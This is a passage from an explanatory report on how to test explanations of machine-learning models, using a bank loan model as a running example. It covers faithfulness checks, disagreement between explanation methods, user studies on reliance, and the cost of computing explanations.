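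$$\mathrm{MPR} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\operatorname{corr}\left(\Phi^{v}(x,f),\,\Phi^{v}(x,\hat f_v)\right)$$

Here $\hat f_v$ is the model with layer $v$ randomised, and a low value is good. A later variant, Random Logit, leaves the model intact and compares the explanation of the predicted answer with the explanation of a different, randomly chosen answer.

The bank could scramble its loan model in the same way. If the debt ratio still ranked first for the refused applicant, the list would probably reflect something about her data or the software. The check can expose a bad method, but a method that passes may still be wrong, because an explanation can change with the model and be false both times. Several research groups have identified confounders in the test, so a failure needs checking too.

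The most direct test uses a model whose correct explanation is already known. Suppose the bank writes a practice model in which the score falls by 0.6 for each unit of debt ratio and the other inputs add to it separately. An applicant has a debt ratio of 0.55, and the average ratio is 0.35. Debt accounts for −0.6 × 0.20 = −0.12 of the difference between her score and the average score, so any software meant to compute this contribution must return −0.12.

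Researchers often build such tests from artificial data in which they know which features matter. Hedström and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because a model can reach the right answers in a way its designers did not intend. The bank's practice model avoids this problem because the bank wrote the formula itself. However, an explanation method that works on a simple formula may still fail on a boosted model with hundreds of interacting trees.

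Two methods can also give different results for the practice model without either being wrong. Plain gradient methods report the slope, which is −0.6. A method that multiplies the slope by the input's value returns −0.6 × 0.55 = −0.33, and SHAP returns −0.12. All three numbers correctly describe the same formula, but the methods can produce three different rankings of the inputs.

### When methods disagree

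Kendall's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree by counting the pairs of items they put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders. The bank's first method ranks the debt ratio first, then the missed payment, then income, while the second ranks income first, then the debt ratio, then the missed payment. They agree on one pair (debt ratio before missed payment) and disagree on the two that involve income, so the correlation is (1 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1.

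Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from American technology and finance companies to find out what practitioners count as disagreement between explanations. Twenty-one said they often got conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

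Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. In the loan example it is 1/2 for $k=2$, as only the debt ratio appears in both top twos.
- Rank agreement also requires the same position. It is 0 here, because debt is first in one list and second in the other.
- Sign agreement requires the same feature with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same position as well.
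- Rank correlation is Spearman's, which uses the differences between ranks. It gives −0.5 for the two loan rankings.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in the same order, here 1/3.

The results depend heavily on the measure. With $k=3$, feature agreement would be a perfect 1, since the example only has three features.

Krishna and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. Two of their datasets were tables. One came from COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and the other, German Credit, covers 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, perhaps because it has twenty features and COMPAS only seven. On news texts, most pairs agreed on the position of less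 than 10% of the top eleven words.

For images, the unit of explanation made a large difference to how closely methods agreed. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both explained whole regions of a picture. Two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS tables, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This pattern would be expected from the practice model. For a purely additive formula, plain gradients and SmoothGrad return the slope, while Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients return the slope times the value (if Integrated Gradients starts from zero).

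In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and Gradient×Input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another 32% were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, which amounts to choosing by plausibility.

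The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. This figure appears to be based on the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements in their own work, so it represents about twelve people. The other two proposed measuring fidelity.

Agreement between several explanation methods doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. Two methods that both replace inputs with averages can make the same mistake. Developers can also train a model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers a training goal and lets developers set how much disagreement they will accept. A bank that trained its model this way would get more consistent explanations, but it would still need to test whether they matched the model.

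### Testing the metrics

Faithfulness metrics also rank explanation methods differently. In one experiment by Hedström and colleagues, the plain gradient method came first of three on one metric and last on another. There is no ground truth to show which metric is right, so the researchers built MetaQuantus, a framework that tests whether a metric is at least consistent.

MetaQuantus checks for two kinds of failure. After a tiny disturbance to the input or the model's weights, too small to change the predicted class, a metric should give similar scores and rank the explanation methods in the same order. After a disturbance large enough to change the predicted class, its scores should get clearly worse. The framework measures each reaction in two ways, through the distribution of the scores (IAC) and through rankings (IEC), and averages the four results, each from 0 to 1:

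$$\mathrm{MC} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mathrm{IAC}_{\mathrm{small}}+\mathrm{IAC}_{\mathrm{large}}+\mathrm{IEC}_{\mathrm{small}}+\mathrm{IEC}_{\mathrm{large}}\right)$$

On ImageNet, none of the ten metrics came close to a perfect score. Pixel-Flipping, which works like deletion, averaged 0.70, while Faithfulness Correlation averaged 0.48. Faithfulness Correlation was especially poor at keeping its rankings after a tiny disturbance, scoring 0.34 when the researchers disturbed the input and 0.33 when they disturbed the model. Those scores are about what chance would give, because the test used three explanation methods and a random shuffle would leave each in its place a third of the time. On the same two measures, Pixel-Flipping scored 0.71 and 0.72, and the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues scored about 0.96.

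A metric can be consistent without being valid, however, as Hedström and colleagues stress. The metric Complexity, which measures how widely an explanation spreads its attributions, kept its rankings perfectly in the same test, but it doesn't run the model and so contains no information about faithfulness. By contrast, metrics that compare a heatmap with the outline of an object hardly reacted when the researchers wrecked the input, probably because almost any heatmap overlaps with a large enough object. This supports the objection in *RISE* to boxes drawn by people.

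All these experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how the metrics would behave on loan applications. The field also had not settled on a standard by 2025. At a seminar that Stumpf and colleagues report on, Timo Speith presented a review of 160 publications that proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations. A claim that one explanation method is "more faithful" than another therefore means little without the metric, the replacement value and the model used to test it.

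A bank would find it hard to defend a faithfulness threshold such as "deletion below 0.45", because a different replacement value could move the score across it. It makes more sense to use the tests to reject software that gets the practice model wrong, gives different main reasons on repeated runs, or returns the same list after the model has been scrambled. Passing these tests justifies some confidence in the software, but does not show that its −0.12 is correct for the real model.

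### Checking the model part by part

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) instead have people explain each part of a model and check the explanation against that part. They represent the model as a graph of calculations, divide it into pieces, and annotate each piece with a claim about what it does and evidence that the claim is true. For the practice loan model, one claim would be that the score falls by 0.06 for every 0.1 increase in debt ratio, and the evidence would be the coefficient.

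A reader needs an explanation of how the pieces of a model combine, as well as of each piece. Merry and colleagues therefore require further annotations for each combination, up to the whole model. A model is inherently explainable if a complete set of valid annotations exists for it, and explained to the extent that somebody has produced them. By this standard, a feature attribution can be evidence for an explanation but is not yet an explanation itself.

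Even a readable type of model can be unreadable if it fails the requirement on combinations. In a regression with 10,000 inputs, each coefficient is easy to explain, but most readers learn nothing useful from being told that all 10,000 add up. A regression with five inputs would be readable, and one with 10,000 might be too if the inputs fell into meaningful groups.

Dense neural networks fail for another reason. Even a small one, with 4 inputs and two layers of 16 neurons, has 336 connections and about $10^{101}$ possible sub-networks, with no visible boundaries between meaningful parts. A huge number of candidates doesn't prove that no search could find the right ones, which weakens this argument. Merry and colleagues present their criterion as sufficient rather than necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way.

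Their main case is PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke over five years. It has 12 predictors and three interactions between them, which it adds up to a number $\eta$. The risk is then

$$\mathrm{Risk} = 1 - S_0^{\exp(\eta)}$$

where $S_0$ is the chance that a reference patient goes five years without such an event, 0.9832 for women. Her risk is therefore 1.68%. The annotation for age claims that each additional year raises the risk by 7–8%. The evidence is the coefficient for women, 0.0756, since $e^{0.0756}\approx 1.078$. One more year takes the reference patient from 1.68% to about 1.81%, and anyone with a calculator can confirm it.

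Other annotations of the same calculator also contain mistakes. Merry and colleagues claim that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the evidence directly below the claim gives 9% for women and 8% for men. They also say diabetes multiplies a woman's risk by about 2.04 at age 40 and 1.43 at age 70, but their own coefficients (0.544, minus 0.0223 for each year above the mean age of 56.1) give 2.47 and 1.26. One annotation calls all the demographic effects statistically significant, while another says family history is not significant in women.

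The paper concludes that every annotation is valid and that PREDICT meets the criterion. By the authors' own distinction, it would be more accurate to call PREDICT explainable but not yet fully explained. The errors are easy to correct and do not affect the model. They were also easy to find, because each claim appears next to its evidence. By contrast, if SHAP software reported 2.04 when the correct value was 2.47, a reader could not detect the error from the output.

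An AI tool, Perplexity, wrote the first draft of the annotations after about two minutes of prompting, and Merry and colleagues spent around two hours refining it. They argue that this is legitimate because people verify the result. The errors suggest that verification is the difficult part, but the preprint still has a placeholder for the number of hours spent on close review. They acknowledge that the method takes a lot of time and doesn't test whether an explanation is useful to anyone. A valid explanation can also describe a model that is wrong about the world.

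The criterion also depends on its audience, since evidence counts only if the intended readers accept it as adequate. This is sensible for a claim about a coefficient, which specialists can settle by calculation. It gives less protection when readers cannot follow the evidence, as most loan applicants could not.

This route is realistic for the bank if an additive model with a dozen or so inputs predicts repayment about as well as its black box. The −0.12 would then be a coefficient multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average, as in the practice model, and the bank would not need a separate metric to show that the figure was faithful.

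## Testing whether people decide better with an explanation

A loan officer may ignore the −0.12 for the debt ratio even if it is correct. She may also take the list as proof that the score is sound and stop reading the file. Testing the model cannot show which of these happens, so somebody has to watch people make decisions.

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations of explanations by how close they come to real use. Tests without people, which include the faithfulness tests, are the furthest from it. Simplified tasks with ordinary volunteers are closer, and real tasks with the people who will use the system are the closest. Tests closer to real use cost more, but a bank learns more from them about its own officers.

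### From questionnaires to live loan files

The easiest way to involve people is a questionnaire in which officers rate how clear, satisfying or trustworthy some explanations are. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, describe four classes of measures: the goodness of the explanation, satisfaction with it, the user's mental model (their idea of how the system works) and the user's performance, which these ratings don't measure.

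Self-reports are a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. The self-reports therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with the advice. The figure was about 7% for how often people used the AI's explanations.

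A more demanding questionnaire tests whether people understand the model itself, for example whether a lower debt ratio raises the score. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared a group given no explanations with groups given feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. A point counterfactual gives one changed value, such as a debt ratio of 35%, while an interval counterfactual gives a range. Only interval counterfactuals significantly improved understanding of the model, although earlier research had also supported point counterfactuals.

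Researchers can also ask people to predict what the model will return for a new application. They can score the answers without knowing who would really repay, because the right answer is whatever the model returns. But a loan officer could correctly predict that the model will refuse an applicant over a missed payment and still not notice that the missed payment was a clerical error.

Decision tasks test whether an explanation helps loan officers decide better. In the simplified version, online volunteers judge invented or historical cases with known answers. Samples can be large, but the volunteers have no training in lending and lose little by approving a bad loan. In a field experiment, loan officers work on live applications under their usual deadlines. This is much slower because a loan may take a year to default. The bank also normally never learns whether an applicant it refused would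 have repaid.

### Liking, understanding and deciding

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a British experiment that measured attitudes, understanding and decisions in the same people. The experiment randomly assigned 8,860 adults to one of four explanations. Each participant imagined being the applicant in five credit decisions and chose whether to accept or challenge each one, earning money for correct answers.

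Two of the decisions were right, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal the algorithm had used incorrect data, in another it had relied on a single feature, and in the third it had ignored relevant features, including an income of £280,000.

The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with the averages for past applicants. The other groups saw which features the algorithm used and how much they mattered, alone, with details of the data, or with both those details and the exact decision rule. The table gives the control group's results and, for each other group, the difference from the control group in percentage points.

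| Outcome | Data (control) | Features | Data and features | Data, features and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the neglect of relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important feature | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
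| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who saw more of the algorithm's workings were better at identifying which feature mattered and felt more confident, but they were worse at judging the decisions. A bank that relied on the confidence ratings, or on the question about which feature mattered, would have rejected the explanation that worked best. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information made errors harder to spot, or led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its logic instead of whether that logic was sensible.

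The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. The control explanation may also have had an unfair advantage, because it put the neglected income next to the average for past applicants, which could have drawn attention to the error.

Low demand for explanations is an equally poor guide to their usefulness. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with help from an AI that predicted default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these improved their accuracy. The bank therefore could not judge how useful the explanation panel is by counting how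 often officers open it.

### Appropriate reliance as two rates

Appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers can have people decide alone, show them the advice, and let them decide again. For a yes-or-no decision, the informative cases are those in which the person and the AI disagree, because exactly one of them is right. These cases give two rates:

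$$R_{\mathrm{switch}}=\frac{\text{switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases with the person wrong, the AI right}}$$

$$R_{\mathrm{resist}}=\frac{\text{refusals to follow the AI's wrong answer}}{\text{cases with the person right, the AI wrong}}$$

In a hypothetical test, the bank's officers disagree with the model in 60 cases. The officer is wrong in 40 of them and the model is wrong in the other 20.

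| | Correct switches | Correct resistance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 30 of 40 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 38 of 60 |
| With explanations | 34 of 40 (85%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 39 of 60 |

The officers followed the model in 42 of the 60 cases without explanations and in 49 with them, and they followed it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. So although the total suggests a slight improvement, the explanations seem to have made the officers more compliant without helping them tell good advice from bad.

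This compliance improves decisions only if the model is right often enough when it disagrees with an officer. Explanations add 0.10 correct decisions for each case where the model is right and remove 0.15 for each case where it is wrong, so they help overall only if the model is right in more than three of every five cases. If the 60 cases had split evenly between right and wrong, explanations would have reduced the expected number of correct decisions from 34.5 to 33.

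*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern when a large language model wrote the explanations. The explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. Average accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and persuasive explanations made decision times longer and more variable.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. The paper concludes that explanations did not measurably reduce people's tendency to overrule bad advice, arguing that they affected the following of right and wrong advice about equally. But we would also expect an equal effect if explanations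 made people follow all advice a little more, and that alone would raise overall appropriate reliance whenever the AI is usually right.

### What the explanation adds to the advice

Meta-analyses pool many experiments and often report Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Likewise, in the invented bank test, an officer who always followed the model would get 40 of the 60 disagreements right, one more than the officers with explanations did.

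Explanations made no significant difference in this meta-analysis. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In an experiment the paper discusses, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone reached 55%, and people with the AI reached 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI again reached 73%, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI reached 90%. The paper suggests that people who are good at a task may also be good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, explanations may do little for officers who predict repayment much worse than the model.

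However, comparing experiments with explanations to experiments without them is imprecise, because they also differ in their tasks, models and participants. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, instead pools comparisons between groups within the same study, using 33 studies of classification tasks. People who got AI advice with explanations did better than people without any support (*g* = 0.52, 4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who got AI advice without explanations (*g* = 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). If accuracy varies between officers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is about one more correct decision in every hundred.

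Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. It was 0.05 (not statistically significant) in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns about bias, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and its interval included zero.

The type of explanation made little difference either. Haag found an effect of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences were not significant. Cau and Spano compared local and global explanations in two controlled studies, one on loan approval, and found that the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor.

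Haag's estimate is a better guide to what the bank's list would add to its score than a newer, more encouraging result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for, read and extract data from experiments on generative AI, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). But this again compares different experiments, and the baseline is people without AI, so stronger models or easier tasks could account for the larger gains. *AutoAnalysis* describes the analysis as exploratory and does not correct for the number of comparisons.

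### Where explanations helped

Explanations can help a lot in particular settings even when their average effect is near zero. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. Workers from an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of whether products had defects, and radiologists made 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays for lung lesions. All participants had AI support, but only some saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image led to the AI's prediction. The heatmaps improved performance in both settings, and the factory workers' median error rate was five times lower with them. This ratio doesn't show how many errors the heatmaps prevented, since a fall from 10% to 2% and one from 1% to 0.2% are both five-fold.

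These participants were experts doing their own kind of work, and they could check the explanation. If the AI reports a defect but highlights a connection that looks fine, a worker has good reason to overrule it. The credit experiment fits this account. Incorrect data was the only error participants could verify directly, by comparing the explanation with the applicant's profile, and the only error that any of the fuller explanations helped them detect.

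Highlights can also mislead. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* simulated inspections in a chocolate factory. Highlights sped up the inspections, but their effect on errors depended heavily on how accurate the AI and the highlights were.

Two field experiments come closer to the bank's situation. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied loan evaluations with a real lender and varied whether evaluators could see the main signals behind the algorithm's recommendation. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that evaluators who saw the signals did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but were more selective about when they overrode it. They tended to do so when its reasons looked inconsistent with each other or with the case. They refused fewer qualified applicants without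 approving significantly more risky ones. Lu gives no effect sizes in the interview, so it is hard to judge how much a bank would gain.

The other experiment, in Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, took place at a major Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better approval decisions when they had both a large amount of information and explanations from the machine. This also makes sense if people need something to check an explanation against. An officer who sees only the score and the list cannot discover that the missed payment was a clerical error.

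Explanations can also help more when people struggle without them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people detected deceptive texts or classified the sentiment of texts. The tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could improve on people's unaided performance, and all three types of explanation reliably helped people detect deception. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what information they lack.

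### The quality of the evidence

Many user studies could not have detected an explanation that failed to help. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, by Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, surveys studies in which medical practitioners evaluated explanations. Reports often left out the interface, the location or the participants' pay. Few studies tested statistical significance, which led to overly optimistic conclusions. Researchers also tended to ask imprecise, overlapping questions and to assess an explanation method without comparing it with anything. If doctors rate a tool 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness, that score alone doesn't show whether they would have rated the prediction higher without an explanation.

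Studies outside medicine can lack comparisons too. Of the 235 reports that met Haag's first criteria (a relevant kind of explanation, a behavioural experiment and a measure of performance), he excluded 82, or about 35%, because they had no control group that worked either unaided or with AI advice alone. He had already excluded 101 others that did not measure how well people performed.

Randomisation was the main concern in the studies Haag kept. Some did not describe how they had assigned people to groups or check whether the groups were similar at the start. Others excluded participants afterwards or had no analysis plan written before the experiment. He was fairly lenient about plans, and still rated a study "low risk" if a missing protocol was its only problem.

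Researchers also measure trust inconsistently. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* reviews 229 full texts. According to its preliminary results, researchers often assess reliance through behaviour but usually measure trust through self-reports, which seldom use standardised scales.

### A test before the bank goes live

The bank should compare at least two groups of officers, one that sees only the score and one that sees both the score and the list. A third group with neither would show whether the AI helps, but it cannot replace the score-only group. In Haag's meta-analysis, comparing explained advice with no support would have made the benefit look almost six times as large as comparing it with unexplained advice.

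The participants should be the bank's own loan officers, working with their usual screens, files and time limits. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 meta-analysis, calls for experiments that let participants learn. A test that gives officers feedback over several weeks could show whether they learn when to distrust the model, while a single afternoon's session mostly measures first impressions.

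The test must also include enough cases in which the model is wrong. Suppose the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct resistance from 40% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the cases are independent, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.40\times 0.60+0.25\times 0.75)}{(0.40-0.25)^2}\approx 149$$

cases in which the officer is right at first and the model is wrong. The invented test had 20. If one file in twenty is of this kind, each group would have to process about 3,000 files.

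Cases handled by the same officer are not fully independent, so the bank needs still more cases. With 15 such cases per officer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, it must multiply 149 by 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, which gives about 360 cases and 24 officers in each group. Detecting a fall of only 5 points, from 40% to 35%, would require almost 1,500 cases per group even without this correction, so a small bank can probably rule out only large harms.

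The bank could reduce the work by running the model on old approved loans whose outcomes it knows and picking more of those the model gets wrong. These borrowers will differ somewhat from the people the bank refuses today. Officers may also become suspicious of a model that errs unusually often, as the model did in three of the five British credit decisions. The bank should therefore report the two rates separately, then weight them by the mix of disagreements it expects in normal work.

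The bank can randomise either officers or files. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes several designs, including parallel groups, in which each person stays in one condition, and interleaved designs, which randomise each task. Interleaving usually requires fewer officers because the bank can compare each officer's decisions with and without explanations. But an officer who learns from one explanation that the model gives missed payments a lot of weight will remember this on the next file, even if that file has no explanation, so parallel groups are safer for testing explanations.

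To measure the two rates, officers must first decide without the score, which may itself make them more independent. If officers will see the score immediately in daily work, some of them should also see it immediately in the test. The bank can still compare how often those officers decide correctly when the model is right and when it is wrong.

Before the test starts, the bank should write down the outcomes, the rules for excluding participants and the result that would stop the launch. Belton and colleagues recorded their outcomes and analysis in an internal protocol before starting. For the loan officers, the main outcomes could be the two rates, with decision time as a secondary outcome and satisfaction reported separately. The bank might stop the launch if correct resistance falls by more than 10 points, provided the sample is large enough to detect a fall of that size.

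Applicants need a separate test, because a list that helps an officer overrule the model may not help someone who has been refused. The bank could send volunteers realistic refusal letters, some with a wrong debt figure or a missed payment that never happened, and count how many volunteers challenge the letters that contain errors.

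## Keeping explanations working in a live system

An explanation method that passed every earlier test can still fail in daily use. During the test with loan officers, the bank could prepare every list in advance and keep the model unchanged. Once the explanations are in service, officers expect the list within seconds of opening a file, developers retrain the model from time to time, and the people who apply for loans change.

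### What an explanation costs to compute

The time needed to compute an explanation depends mainly on how the software derives it from the model. LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works for any model, run the model many times per explanation, so they are slow if the model is slow. TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and collections of them, such as boosted models, but it calculates each feature's contribution directly from the structure of the trees.

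In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) timed TreeSHAP explaining 1,000 cases per model on a server processor (Intel Xeon E5-2698 v4). *Rule of Thumb* (2026) gives times for 7,896 explanations on home-loan data. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) explained a much slower predictor that relies on a tabular foundation model, a large pretrained network that can make predictions for tables it has never seen.

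| Method | Model | Data | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 10 shallow trees | 48,842 census records, 14 features | 0.004 ms |
| TreeSHAP | 1,000 deep trees | the same | 7.8 ms |
| TreeSHAP | 10,000 deep trees | 70,000 small pictures, 784 features | 52 ms |
| SHAP | logistic regression | home loans | 66 ms |
| LIME | logistic regression | home loans | 293 ms |
| FastSHAP | foundation-model predictor | ten tables, at most 1,600 training rows each | 27 ms |
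| LIME | foundation-model predictor | the same | 14.6 s |
| KernelSHAP | foundation-model predictor | the same | 53.7 s |

The rows come from different studies and models, so only large differences between them mean much. The home loan test ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies per explanation instead of the usual 5,000, so LIME looks faster there than it normally is.

A bank that refuses 2,000 applications a day would need about 16 seconds of computing to explain a day's refusals with TreeSHAP on 1,000 deep trees. KernelSHAP on the foundation-model predictor would need 30 hours on the kind of machine Eisenberg and colleagues used, so the bank would fall further behind every day unless it bought more machines. More detailed explanations also take longer. When Wettenstein and colleagues computed how pairs of inputs act together, the time for the 1,000 deep trees rose from 7.8 to 325 ms per case.

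Refusal letters can be produced in an overnight run, but an officer's list is needed sooner. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, treats a two-second delay as too long for a dashboard refresh. However, it measures the average delay, which can hide the long delays that annoy people. If 95 out of 100 lists take 0.1 seconds and the other five take 20 seconds each, the average is only 1.1 seconds.

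### What the faster versions change

The version of TreeSHAP in the table is faster partly because it computes a slightly different quantity. It fills in unknown inputs using counts of training cases stored in the trees, rather than comparing the applicant with a chosen group of other applicants. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce different explanations for two trees whose scores match for every applicant.

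Background SHAP avoids this problem by using an explicit reference group, but its computing time grows with the number of explanations times the size of the group. *WOODELF-HD* (2026), which presents a faster algorithm, extrapolates from a run with only ten reference cases to estimate that the standard software would take several days on a fraud dataset with a large reference group. If the bank switched versions of SHAP to save time, the −0.12 for the debt ratio could change even though the model had not.

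Software updates can have a similar effect. Wettenstein and colleagues found that the older TreeSHAP became numerically unstable in trees more than 32 levels deep, so the contributions no longer added up properly. Their replacement fixes this and ran between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast on an ordinary processor. It is now part of the code of XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. A bank that installs the update may get slightly different figures when it recalculates the explanations for old refusals.

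FastSHAP instead trains a second model, an explainer, to predict the SHAP values. In experiments by Eisenberg and colleagues, training such an explainer took 41 to 105 seconds per table. Once trained, the explainer added almost nothing to prediction time.

Accepting some approximation error can make explanations much faster to produce. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents a model that returns its own approximate SHAP values with each prediction. On one table, KernelSHAP took 4,016 seconds to produce 50 explanations, while the new model took 0.08 seconds. Across six other tables, the approximation had an average $R^2$ of 0.963, so its errors amounted to about 4% of the variation in the KernelSHAP values.

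This means that a typical error is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the values ($\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$). If attributions at the bank have a standard deviation of 0.10, a typical error is 0.02. The attributions for the applicant's debt ratio and missed payment differ by only 0.03, so with independent, normally distributed errors, the software would put these two reasons in the wrong order about one time in seven.

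The bank could also use a model that needs no separate explainer. Eisenberg and colleagues propose a predictor that fits a small linear formula for each case and uses its coefficients both to predict and to explain. It was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model behind it. But the coefficients don't show how an input affected the choice of similar cases used to fit the formula, so an input with a coefficient of zero may still have influenced the result.

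### Who uses explanations, and for what

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) is the usual source on how explanations are used in practice. It draws on interviews with about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Roughly thirty of those people described how their organisations used explanations. Most of the explanations went to engineers, who used them to debug models and check them before release. The paper lists eight deployed uses, none of them for the people affected by the decisions. Five were for engineers and three were for specialists who worked with the model's output (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators).

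The lender on that list judged its explanations by completeness, meaning whether the feature contributions add up to the model's output. SHAP meets this criterion by design, so meeting it would not show that the explanations helped a loan officer.

Interviewees had several reasons for not showing explanations to outsiders. Explanations often conflicted with what experts believed, and some kinds were too slow to compute in real time. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find. Detailed explanations might also help someone reconstruct private data.

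Newer studies suggest a wider audience. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people about a recent project that used an explanation method. Respondents could choose more than one audience, and 62% chose machine learning specialists, 50% experts in other fields and 29% non-experts. Debugging was a goal for 53%, while only three people mentioned compliance with regulations. However, 71% of respondents were academics and only six worked in industry. The question was also about the intended audience, so the answers don't show that any non-expert received an explanation from a live system.

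*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, provides better evidence of change inside companies. It finds that since 2023 practitioners have made explanation toolkits part of their daily work, including audits, and that they increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to show what matters to a particular audience. Adapting them is sensible but can introduce errors. If the bank left income out of the refused applicant's list to keep it short, the remaining figures would add up to −0.21 instead of −0.18.

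These studies mostly extend the 2019 findings rather than overturn them. Developers still seem to be the largest audience for explanations and debugging a leading purpose, although specialists in other fields now matter more. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of news recommendation, still relies on Bhatt and colleagues for the finding that engineers mainly use explanations to debug and develop models. There is still little evidence about people in the applicant's position.

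Practitioners disagree about how well the methods serve them. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen people who work with language models, ten of them in industry. Of the fifteen, 73% reported low satisfaction, while 76% of respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey said explanations had helped moderately or significantly. The two groups worked on different problems, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer a survey about them.

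In the same survey, 29% of respondents had trouble with computing resources or data, 38% had trouble fitting explanations into their existing workflow, and 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Almost a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Faster software would not solve most of these problems.

### When the data or the model changes

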